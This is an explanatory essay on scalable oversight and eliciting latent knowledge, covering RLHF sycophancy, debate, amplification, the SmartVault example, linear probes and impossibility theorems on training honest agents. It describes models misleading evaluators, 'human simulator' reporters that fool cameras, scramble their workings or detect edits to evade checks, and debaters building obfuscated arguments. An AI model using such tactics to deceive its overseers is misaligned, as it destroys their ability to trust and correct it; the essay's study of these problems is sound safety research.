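# Does Scalable Oversight Need to Read What a Model Believes? Probes and Their Place in Alignment Plans

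## Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to help people correctly supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. It is needed because developers shape language models largely through human judgment. People, or programs that imitate them, grade a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn good grades. A grader who knows less than the model can grade only what the model shows, so some researchers want to look past the output and find out what the model itself takes to be true. One tool for this is the probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations.

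The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses according to a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them and do most of the rating. The truth affects training only through the ratings, so the result is good only to the extent that the ratings reflect the truth.

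For many tasks, human ratings track the quality of a model's output well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can do with them. People can classify an image themselves, so a model can learn by copying them. Hardly anyone could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it, so a model can learn from their judgments. Either way, a bad output gets a bad grade, and training makes the model less likely to repeat it. The grades become unreliable when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to detect. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person might be able to judge the outcome after several years, which is far too slow to train on. Developers then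 use a quicker proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model under strong pressure to raise satisfaction may learn to make its results look better than they are.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it later judged had probably made the problem worse. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

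Controlled evidence is more limited. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that after RLHF, human evaluators under time pressure approved of a model's outputs more often, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, identifies serious faults in the code. The code never gave the reward model the story that the questions were about, and it gave the model in training a version so short that some 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When the critics repaired one set-up and moved it to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with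 human evaluators.

So the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It also shows, by accident, what happens in training when the judge cannot check the answers. When the critics put the missing-story faults back and kept the newer model, the model stayed near chance and did not learn to game the reward. Training with such a judge therefore does not always lead to deception, but it did not teach either model to answer correctly.

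Scalable oversight tries to make the grade reflect information that the supervisor lacks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the aim as evaluating and steering a more capable system with far fewer resources than the system uses, even when the overseer could not reproduce its reasoning. The overseer is the person who grades or approves the output, with or without AI help. The two main proposals, debate and amplification, both provide that help.

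In debate, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, without surveying every destination. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter.

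In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, hands each to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer better than the model could have given alone. The model then learns to produce that combined answer directly, so its copies can give better help with harder questions in the next round. The copies answer independently and, unlike the systems in a debate, are not rewarded for defending a position. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person, so their results do not show whether people can split up real questions well enough.

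### The SmartVault

In both schemes, the overseer still works from the systems' outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which the output may leave out the one fact that matters.

An AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that people do not know how to operate. The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People watch predicted videos and mark which ones look good, and a second model learns to imitate their marks. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

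Suppose that one action sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so the people approve the sequence. The prediction is correct. If the predictor had not worked out in some form that the camera would stop showing the real room, it would have predicted an empty pedestal. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model has worked out and the overseer cannot observe. The 2021 report presents the point as an intuition and puts the word "knows" in quotation marks.

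More cameras would help for a while, but the report objects that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool those too, and that people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. It proposes getting the answer from the predictor instead, through a *reporter*, a component trained to answer questions about what another model knows. In the vault, the reporter is a second output branch on the predictor. It shares the computation that works out what is happening, but it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" instead of producing video. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so the developer would train the reporter on easy scenes, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it still answers correctly in hard ones.

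Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* answers from the predictor's own view of the situation. Perhaps the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country"; the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into one of those phrases. The *human simulator* answers what the human evaluator would conclude from the video and the list of actions. As Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates, the two agree when the camera picture is accurate and part ways when it is not:

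| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Yes | No |

People can label scenes like those in the first two rows. The reporters give identical answers there, so they have identical training loss (the error score that training reduces), and the data don't favour the direct translator. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers. If the developer ends up with the human simulator, the search again favours any plan that fools the camera.

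### Activations, probes and AUROC

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one can build, limited to a single yes-or-no question. While a neural network processes an input it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer; these are its activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. In a large model one such list runs to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. With weights (2, −1), a bias of −0.5 and an activation of (1.2, 0.4), the score is

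$$2 \times 1.2 + (-1) \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

and the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

If the question is whether a statement is true, this probe puts the chance at 82%.

To train a probe, a researcher usually runs a set of statements through the network, records the activations, labels each statement true or false, and adjusts the probe's weights and bias until its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Training doesn't change the network. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for such a direction without labels. The difficulty with the vault also arises for a probe trained on people's labels, because on statements that people judge correctly, a direction that tracks truth and one that tracks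 what people would accept fit the labels equally well.

Researchers commonly grade probes by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a lie detector gives two lies the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest statements 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.75.

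A detector's score depends on the test cases as much as on the detector. One probing method had scored 0.993 on models deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, but when Wen and colleagues applied it to their own RLHF-trained models, it did no better than chance. Those models came from the disputed training runs, so this result calls for the same caution as the rest of the study. Still, the high score did not guarantee that the method would detect a different kind of error.

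AUROC also doesn't account for how rare lies are. If one statement in a thousand is a lie, a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements will raise more than fifty false alarms for every lie it catches, even though its AUROC looks excellent.

### Truthful and honest

Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would yield only what the model believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that everyday speech runs together. A *truthful* system states only what is true, and an *honest* system states only what it believes to be true. For every statement S:

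$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy so good that the predictor also mistakes it for the real stone. A direct translator will answer that the diamond is on the pedestal, which is false but honest, because it reports what the predictor believes.

Measurements also suggest that a model can have accurate beliefs without being honest about them. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then put them in situations that rewarded a falsehood, and counted a lie whenever the second answer contradicted the first. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The test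 assumes that models answer the neutral questions candidly. A model that always answered as the human simulator does could give the same misleading answer both times and pass.

Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty, because then nobody has to settle what it means for an AI system to believe something. A system that gains from a falsehood could also satisfy an honesty standard by coming to believe the falsehood. These are good reasons where someone can find out whether a statement is true. The overseer of the SmartVault cannot, and may find it easier to learn whether an answer matches what the predictor has worked out than whether the diamond is there.

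The case for using probes to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor depends on two questions. The first is whether the supervisor needs access to what the model believes, or whether methods such as debate can draw correct answers from its outputs alone. The second is whether probes can provide that access if it is needed, assuming the model has anything that deserves to be called a belief.

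## The argument that overseers need access to beliefs

The case for reading a model's beliefs starts from the claim that grading a model's answers during training, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the model will answer honestly once nobody can grade its answers.

1. A strong enough model will know decisive facts that its overseer does not, such as whether the diamond is really on the pedestal.
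2. Feedback in training can depend only on what the evaluator is able to judge.
3. The direct translator and the human simulator can earn the same reward on every training question.
4. So rewarding the answers that an evaluator judges correct does not guarantee an honest model.

The list does not mention activations, so the argument needs another step to get from line 4 to the claim that overseers must read a model's beliefs. That step is harder to defend than any of the lines above.

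Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had worked on versions of this problem before the SmartVault report. One is how an overseer can evaluate an agent's action when the agent knows more about the action than the overseer does. *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer could then use everything the agent knows, but only if the overseer understands something about the agent's "mental architecture".

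*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) shifted the problem from checking a model's actions to checking its claims about facts. If a model predicts what Alice will say next, anyone can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak. The model may also represent her thoughts in detail, because thoughts help to predict words, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. Christiano called such information inaccessible and thought it very plausible that AI systems would build up important stores of it. The essay also described a forerunner of the human simulator, a policy that gives whichever answer it predicts will most please the person training it.

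The premise that models will know more than their overseers is a forecast, and it could come true even if models have no sensors that people lack. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for one party to know what another does not. The first is to observe more. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, but they did not observe Neptune directly until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. The second is to draw better conclusions from the same observations. A drone streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator, who cannot interpret the scanner's clouds of points. The drone's AI uses the same points to work out the size and shape of nearby objects. In a case like this, an overseer who had all the model's data would still know less than the model.

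Feedback depends, almost by definition, on what the evaluator can judge, but a better instrument may make it possible to check a fact that nobody can check today. Developers can use such instruments to improve their training labels on some questions, though Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the two reporters really tie, and whether anything breaks the tie.

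### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues express the problem in causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables where arrows stand for causal influence and special nodes represent an agent's decisions and its reward. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures sunshine itself. The developers see only the same report, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

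One diagram represents the world as it is and another represents the agent's beliefs about it. Write $o$ for everything the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ for probabilities under the agent's own model. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest exactly when no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights:

$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

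Suppose the weather model assigns a probability of 40% to sun, 35% to cloud and 25% to rain. "Sun" is then the honest answer, even though the model assigns a 60% probability to the sun not shining. A model that assigned 99% to sun would give the same answer. An overseer therefore loses useful information, since "the diamond is on the pedestal" counts as honest even at 51%. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because today's language models mostly assert things and rarely state probabilities.

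A perfect grader can easily reward honesty without access to the agent's beliefs, because an agent rewarded only for true answers does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that observes enough to identify the truth gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. Their two main theorems concern graders that can make mistakes.

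In Theorem 5.1 the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training. Let $E$ be the answer the evaluator will take to be correct. A mistake is learnable when the best prediction of $E$ differs from the best guess about the truth:

$$\arg\max_{y} \Pr(E = y \mid o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_{y} \Pr(Y = y \mid o)$$

("Arg max" means the most probable value.) Under this condition, every robustly capable agent, meaning one that earns the highest expected reward available, is dishonest. Reward depends on matching the evaluator, so an optimal agent gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. An agent that capable also has an accurate model of the world, so it doesn't believe that answer. This proof covers almost all settings in which the answer affects only the reward and the best policy depends on the state of the world.

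Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training and errs only under some condition that training never includes. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still produce an *evaluation simulator*, which is the human simulator generalised to any grader, human or automated. Throughout training, the same answers achieve both the goal of stating the truth and the goal of stating what the evaluator will conclude. An agent that always aims at the evaluator's conclusion therefore does as well in training as an honest one, and an indifferent strategy may output it. The two agents' answers differ only when the evaluator is wrong.

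### A thousand snippets of code

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a model that predicts whether pieces of code are correct. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. An engineer correctly labels 1,000 snippets, 600 as sound and 400 as faulty. Another 50 snippets contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, but the model has detected all 50.

| Snippets | Human simulator | Direct translator |
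|---|---|---|
| 600 sound, in training | 600 right | 600 right |
| 400 with visible bugs, in training | 400 right | 400 right |
| 50 with hidden bugs, outside training | 0 right | 50 right |

Both reporters earn 1,000 points out of 1,000. Their scores would still be equal after labelling 100,000 more snippets of the same kind. An audit by the same engineer would wrongly favor the human simulator, because the engineer would agree with it about all 50 hidden bugs and mark all the direct translator's warnings as false alarms.

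Now suppose the engineer always overlooks one type of bug and so labels 10 of the faulty training snippets "correct". The human simulator reproduces the mistake and keeps its 1,000 points, while the direct translator drops to 990. Theorem 5.1 covers this situation. If the 10 wrong labels were random slips, neither reporter could anticipate them and neither would gain. Developers can therefore remove the penalty for honesty and restore the tie by training only on snippets where the engineer is reliable. The theorem also applies only to agents that collect all the available reward, so it would not cover a real model, which could answer honestly and forgo 10 points in 1,000.

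An obvious way to break the tie is to have someone plant the hidden bugs. Whoever planted them knows the right labels, so a reporter that simulates the engineer now gets 50 answers wrong. In the SmartVault report, Christiano and colleagues consider a similar setup in which one person operates the vault's machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could find a hundred software vulnerabilities. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong.

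Their counterexample is a reporter that reasons as a much more thorough person would and checks all hundred. It matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when an attack relies on something no person understands, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory. With planted cases, then, a reporter has to simulate a better evaluator to match the labels. This helps in practice because fewer attacks will fool a better evaluator, but the logical problem remains. AI assistants could improve the evaluator further, though Christiano and colleagues argue that a gap may remain even then.

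### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. Theorem 5.2 also requires indifference, which is easy to confuse with depending only on behaviour. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, may reliably arrive at one of two reporters that behave identically in training. It would then not be indifferent, even though it depends only on behaviour.

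The formal definition of indifference is looser than the word suggests. A strategy counts as indifferent when it may output either agent "for all the developers know". The theorem is therefore about assurance. Developers who cannot rule out an evaluation simulator cannot be certain they have avoided one, which is true but close to restating the assumption. The more useful result is that a solution must supply a reason to expect training to favour the honest agent.

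The theorem also assigns no probabilities. It applies equally to a strategy that produces an honest model 999 times in 1,000 and to one that does so once. An overseer cannot estimate the success rate from ordinary use, because the failures occur on questions the overseer cannot check. Without this problem, the theorem would matter little in practice, since few engineers would reject a method just because it lacks certainty. Estimating the rate takes experiments in which researchers know the truth and keep it from the evaluator.

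Two further assumptions concern belief itself. The first is that the agent's model contains the same variables as the world, so every question refers to something the agent represents. This sets aside ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts do not line up with the concepts in the question. The second is that the agent's beliefs form a causal model with definite probabilities. Friedl and colleagues support this with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which holds that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model if it performs almost optimally under every change to its environment, an idealised standard. If an actual language model has no definite probability for a statement, the definition of honesty cannot be applied, and Friedl and colleagues' own theorem does not cover that model. This limits the argument that the simplifications only strengthen the result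 because honesty is hard to guarantee even when beliefs are tidy.

Another objection is that economics already has methods for getting people to reveal private information. A proper scoring rule bases a forecaster's payment on their stated probabilities and the eventual outcome, so that they maximise their expected payment by stating their real probabilities. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues answer that these schemes work on people whose goals are already fixed, by paying them in the situation at hand. Training, however, has to shape a model's goals so that it answers honestly after deployment, when its answers are no longer rewarded. A scoring rule also needs the true outcome, which the overseer lacks.

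### The reply from simplicity

The most direct reply to the argument is that training tends to find simple settings of a network's weights among the many that fit the same data. If the direct translator is the simpler reporter, training will tend to find it even if another reporter earns the same reward.

There is a good case that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The vault's predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to look up the answer and put it into words. The human simulator has to model how people reason from a video to a conclusion. Christiano and colleagues themselves call it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly.

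In their counterexample, the size of the human simulator depends only on how complicated human reasoning is, whereas the size of the direct translator depends on the predictor. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing human reasoning takes 10 million parameters. Translating from a small predictor with fairly human concepts takes 1 million, and translating from a far larger predictor with alien concepts takes 50 million. A preference for the simpler reporter would then favour the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one, where the overseer needs honesty more. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this growth with a predictor that represents a room as low-level physics, so a reporter must identify atoms, then molecules, then solid objects before it can count the people in the room. They concede that the example isn't particularly realistic.

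The contrast between looking up an answer and simulating a person may also be overstated for language models. A network trained on human writing has to predict what people would say, so it may already represent what a person would conclude. The human simulator would then only need to look that up. Which reporter is simpler in a real network is an empirical question, and Christiano and Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, have disagreed about it.

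### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Developers do not have to rely on whatever bias training happens to have. They can add a *regulariser*, a penalty for some feature of the reporter other than its answers, so that training minimises a sum:

$$\text{total} = \text{error on labelled questions} + \text{penalty}$$

Both reporters have the same error, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a feature that always results in a larger penalty for the human simulator.

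Computing time is one thing that might favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator must work out what a person would think. But if the predictor has ten trillion internal variables, the translator might have to consult a great many of them for a single answer, and the questions that people can label may take only modest reasoning to simulate. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less damaging than the one about complexity. They left open the possibility that training questions that require hard enough inference might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

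Another idea is to penalise a reporter for reading late parts of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, whereas the direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond, so the penalty should favour the translator. This can fail if a robber rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops there to avoid the penalty will answer "safe" and be wrong whenever the theft goes ahead.

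A third penalty applies to reporters that work with too many predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one network. It might check whether the diamond is present by testing whether two internal variables are equal, and those variables would mean something else in another network. The human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. However, it can avoid the penalty by first checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

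Christiano and colleagues are least sure of their case against consistency checks. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and well hidden in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only where a person could see it, so a reviewer who compares its answers may become suspicious. To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons, and honesty might be easier. They suspect that a cheating strategy always exists and that a reporter could sometimes find it quickly, but they call this argument far from watertight.

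In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the Center had already published. The Center then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, several of which appear here.

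| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are sensitive to the predictor's internal state | Different events can produce the same video, and only the translator's answers differ | The reporter treats the state as a random seed and picks any story that fits the video |
| Penalise a reporter if another model can use its workings to predict people | The simulator contains a model of human reasoning | The simulator scrambles its workings so that no other model can use them |
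| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | Accurate answers carry useful information | The reporter encodes information in its phrasing, or in answers that people cannot check |
| Require similar internal states to give similar answers | The simulator's answer flips when a fake screen goes up just too fast for the camera | If the predictor stores sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
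| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may discard what the reporter needs to guess human beliefs | The compressor simulates the human and keeps only what bears on human conclusions |
| Edit the state to change one answer, then check whether the others still make sense | Honest answers should change together, as the facts would | The reporter detects the edit and describes what a person would expect in the imagined case |

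The Center notes that another family of strategies resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that a system made honest while it is weak will stay honest because each later step in training needs only a small change. Developers would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalise large differences between successive reporters. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of representing the world. The predictor might at first average a small contribution from the new method into its predictions, so that its outputs change smoothly. The honest reporter would still need a whole new translation scheme as soon as the new method appeared, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of what the predictor knows and simulate a person for the rest, so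 an overseer who had tested it on older kinds of knowledge would have good reason to trust it but would be wrong to do so.

Christiano and colleagues test strategies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. They reject a strategy if the breaker finds one coherent failure, however unlikely, because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI passes human ability, with little time to replace it. Nobody in the contest produced a guarantee, but this doesn't show that any of the penalties would fail on a real network, because neither the report nor the contest tested them on one. Some of the counterexamples also depend on further unfavorable assumptions. The Center was unsure whether its counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, and expected that in practice the best compressor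 would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

### From judged answers to activations

When a model's answers cannot settle whether it is honest, reading its activations may not settle it either. In the SmartVault example, the reporter is a branch of the predictor, so it already reads the predictor's activations. This arrangement can still produce a human simulator, which takes the predicted video from the activations, works out what a person would conclude from it, and ignores the rest.

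The choice between reporters depends on the evidence, and in the vault that evidence still consists of human labels. The same holds for a probe trained on the 1,000 snippets. The labels don't favor a direction that tracks whether the code works over one that tracks the engineer's approval, and if the probe settled on the approval direction, it would miss all 50 hidden bugs.

A developer who records every activation is in the same position as the drone's operator, who receives every point from the laser scanner but cannot interpret them. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the activations are observable but the belief is still latent.

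Activations do provide some information that answers do not. Every penalty described above uses information about how a reporter works, and Christiano and colleagues consider some such information necessary, because many reporters earn the same reward and some of them will later give misleading answers. A linear probe is also so simple that it is very unlikely to simulate a person's reasoning by itself. It can report a human verdict only if the network has already computed that verdict or something that closely tracks it. This rules out the elaborate cheats in the table but leaves the narrower worry that the network represents "people would accept this" at least as prominently as "this is true". Such a representation is very useful to a network trained on human writing and human ratings.

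The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the claim that overseers need access to beliefs, namely that an overseer who wants assurance needs a reason to trust a model's answers beyond the fact that evaluators approved similar ones. A probe could provide that reason if something other than ordinary human labels tied it to what the model believes, such as a logical property that beliefs should have, or test cases where the developer knows the truth and the usual evaluator would get it wrong. Good evidence about which solutions training tends to find would also provide a reason, without any probe. If debate or an AI assistant could make the evaluator aware of the decisive facts, the human simulator would start reporting them too, and the overseer could learn about the missing diamond without reading anything inside the model.

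## Whether debate and assisted judging can do without it

Debate is supposed to reveal the decisive facts through competition. A system that gives a false answer faces an opponent that has about the same knowledge and is rewarded for exposing the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder traces the function step by step and defends the value. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The human judge can now look up which version is running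 without having read the rest of the code.

Each round narrows the dispute, so the judge's work stays small even when the full argument is huge. If every round halves the remaining argument, a million steps are reduced to one in 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues formalized this idea, proving that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can still settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

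If lies are harder to defend than to refute, the overseer doesn't need to know what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described the hope that every answer people rely on would ultimately rest on something a person fully understood. People could then use the model as a tool, with little need to defer to it.

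### When the assistants work as intended

In the SmartVault report, Christiano and colleagues reply by assuming that debate, amplification or something similar succeeds in producing AI assistants that do science and honestly describe what they find, as far as their abilities and time allow. "Science" here covers any process by which people revise their picture of the world in ways they understand, from reading a book to running an experiment. With such help, the person operating the vault during training could plan kinds of tampering that no unaided person would think of, and label them correctly. A reporter that simulates an unaided person would get those labels wrong. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if both worked.

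Gradient descent may learn things more efficiently than any explainable process can, because it can make changes that nobody could explain. The assistants can pass on only what they can explain, so they may need more effort to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might take far less compute to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

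Suppose, with invented figures, that the vault's predictor costs $100 million to train and that assistants able to explain everything it has learned would cost $10 billion. A developer with $110 million gets assistants that can explain only part of it. People use them to label every case they can understand with that help. A reporter that gives the answers these assisted people would give matches all the labels. Then the vault's AI finds a plan that exploits an effect in the camera's transistors which the assistants could not explain, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Such plans need not be rare, because the AI's search favours them.

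This counterexample depends on a limit on cost. Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than training the same AI without safeguards, because developers may otherwise skip the safeguards. On the invented figures, a developer could avoid the problem by spending a hundred times as much. Christiano and colleagues also claim only that the gap is plausible, and they accept that explanation could be the more efficient way to gain some kinds of knowledge.

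People might close the gap by gaining the same advantage as gradient descent. In a speculative proposal called imitative generalisation, a computer searches through possible changes to people's understanding of the world, estimates how well people would predict the data with each change, and keeps the best one. That change might explain transistors to people who already understand rooms and robbers, so that they could recognise the transistor attack and label it correctly.

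The other counterexample is that the best picture of the world may contain no diamonds. It might consist of a billion quantities and rules for updating them, with none of the quantities standing for a familiar object. People who followed the rules could forecast every pixel of the video and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues compare this extreme form of ontology mismatch to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. They don't consider the situation hopeless, because matching the code to everyday things might take only a few years, even if discovering it by ordinary science would take tens of thousands, and the right match could be obvious once someone found it. But they lack a general account of how people would recognise the right match, and a search for a reporter that merely fits people's labels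 could end at the human simulator again.

Ontology mismatch is just as much of a problem for probes, since anyone who trains one also has to connect the predictor's quantities with the word "diamond". The argument that explaining the model's knowledge takes too many resources gives more support to looking inside the model, because the model has already acquired that knowledge in training.

### One wrong step in a thousand

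Debate may not work as well as the SmartVault report assumes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano found several ways for a dishonest debater to avoid defeat and changed the rules to block most of them. They had no fix for one of these, the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

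Suppose a false claim rests on 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the claim is false but does not know where the error is, so it can say only that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error, and needs to check 950 for a 95% chance. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either, because the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error about ten times in a row, and will guess right every time in roughly one debate in a thousand.

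A dishonest debater can attack a true claim with 1,000 correct steps by insisting that there must be an error somewhere. The judge then sees almost exactly the same thing as before: a long argument, an opponent who cannot point to a flaw, and steps that are correct whenever anyone checks them. If the judge trusts such arguments, false claims will get through, but if not, honest debaters will lose when they defend true ones.

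These arguments are easy to build. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, so at least one must be false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, "if A, then F" counts as true by the rules of logic, so only A is false. Nobody can tell which one is false without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each of the two statements in the same way to get four, still with only one false. After ten rounds of splitting, 1,023 of the 1,024 statements are true.

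Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify these arguments. Length didn't help, because honest arguments on the same physics questions were also long. Some had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the final statements differed very little, at most about 100% versus 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

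Some long arguments are still safe to trust. If a 1,000-step argument can reach a false conclusion only when at least 50 steps are wrong, then checking 60 steps at random will expose a false conclusion about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify arguments that are either robust in this way or short enough to search for a flaw. They believed many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

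### Making the debaters bet

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. In the final round, human judgment replaces the estimate. The prover gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one, in proportion to the estimator's error in both cases.

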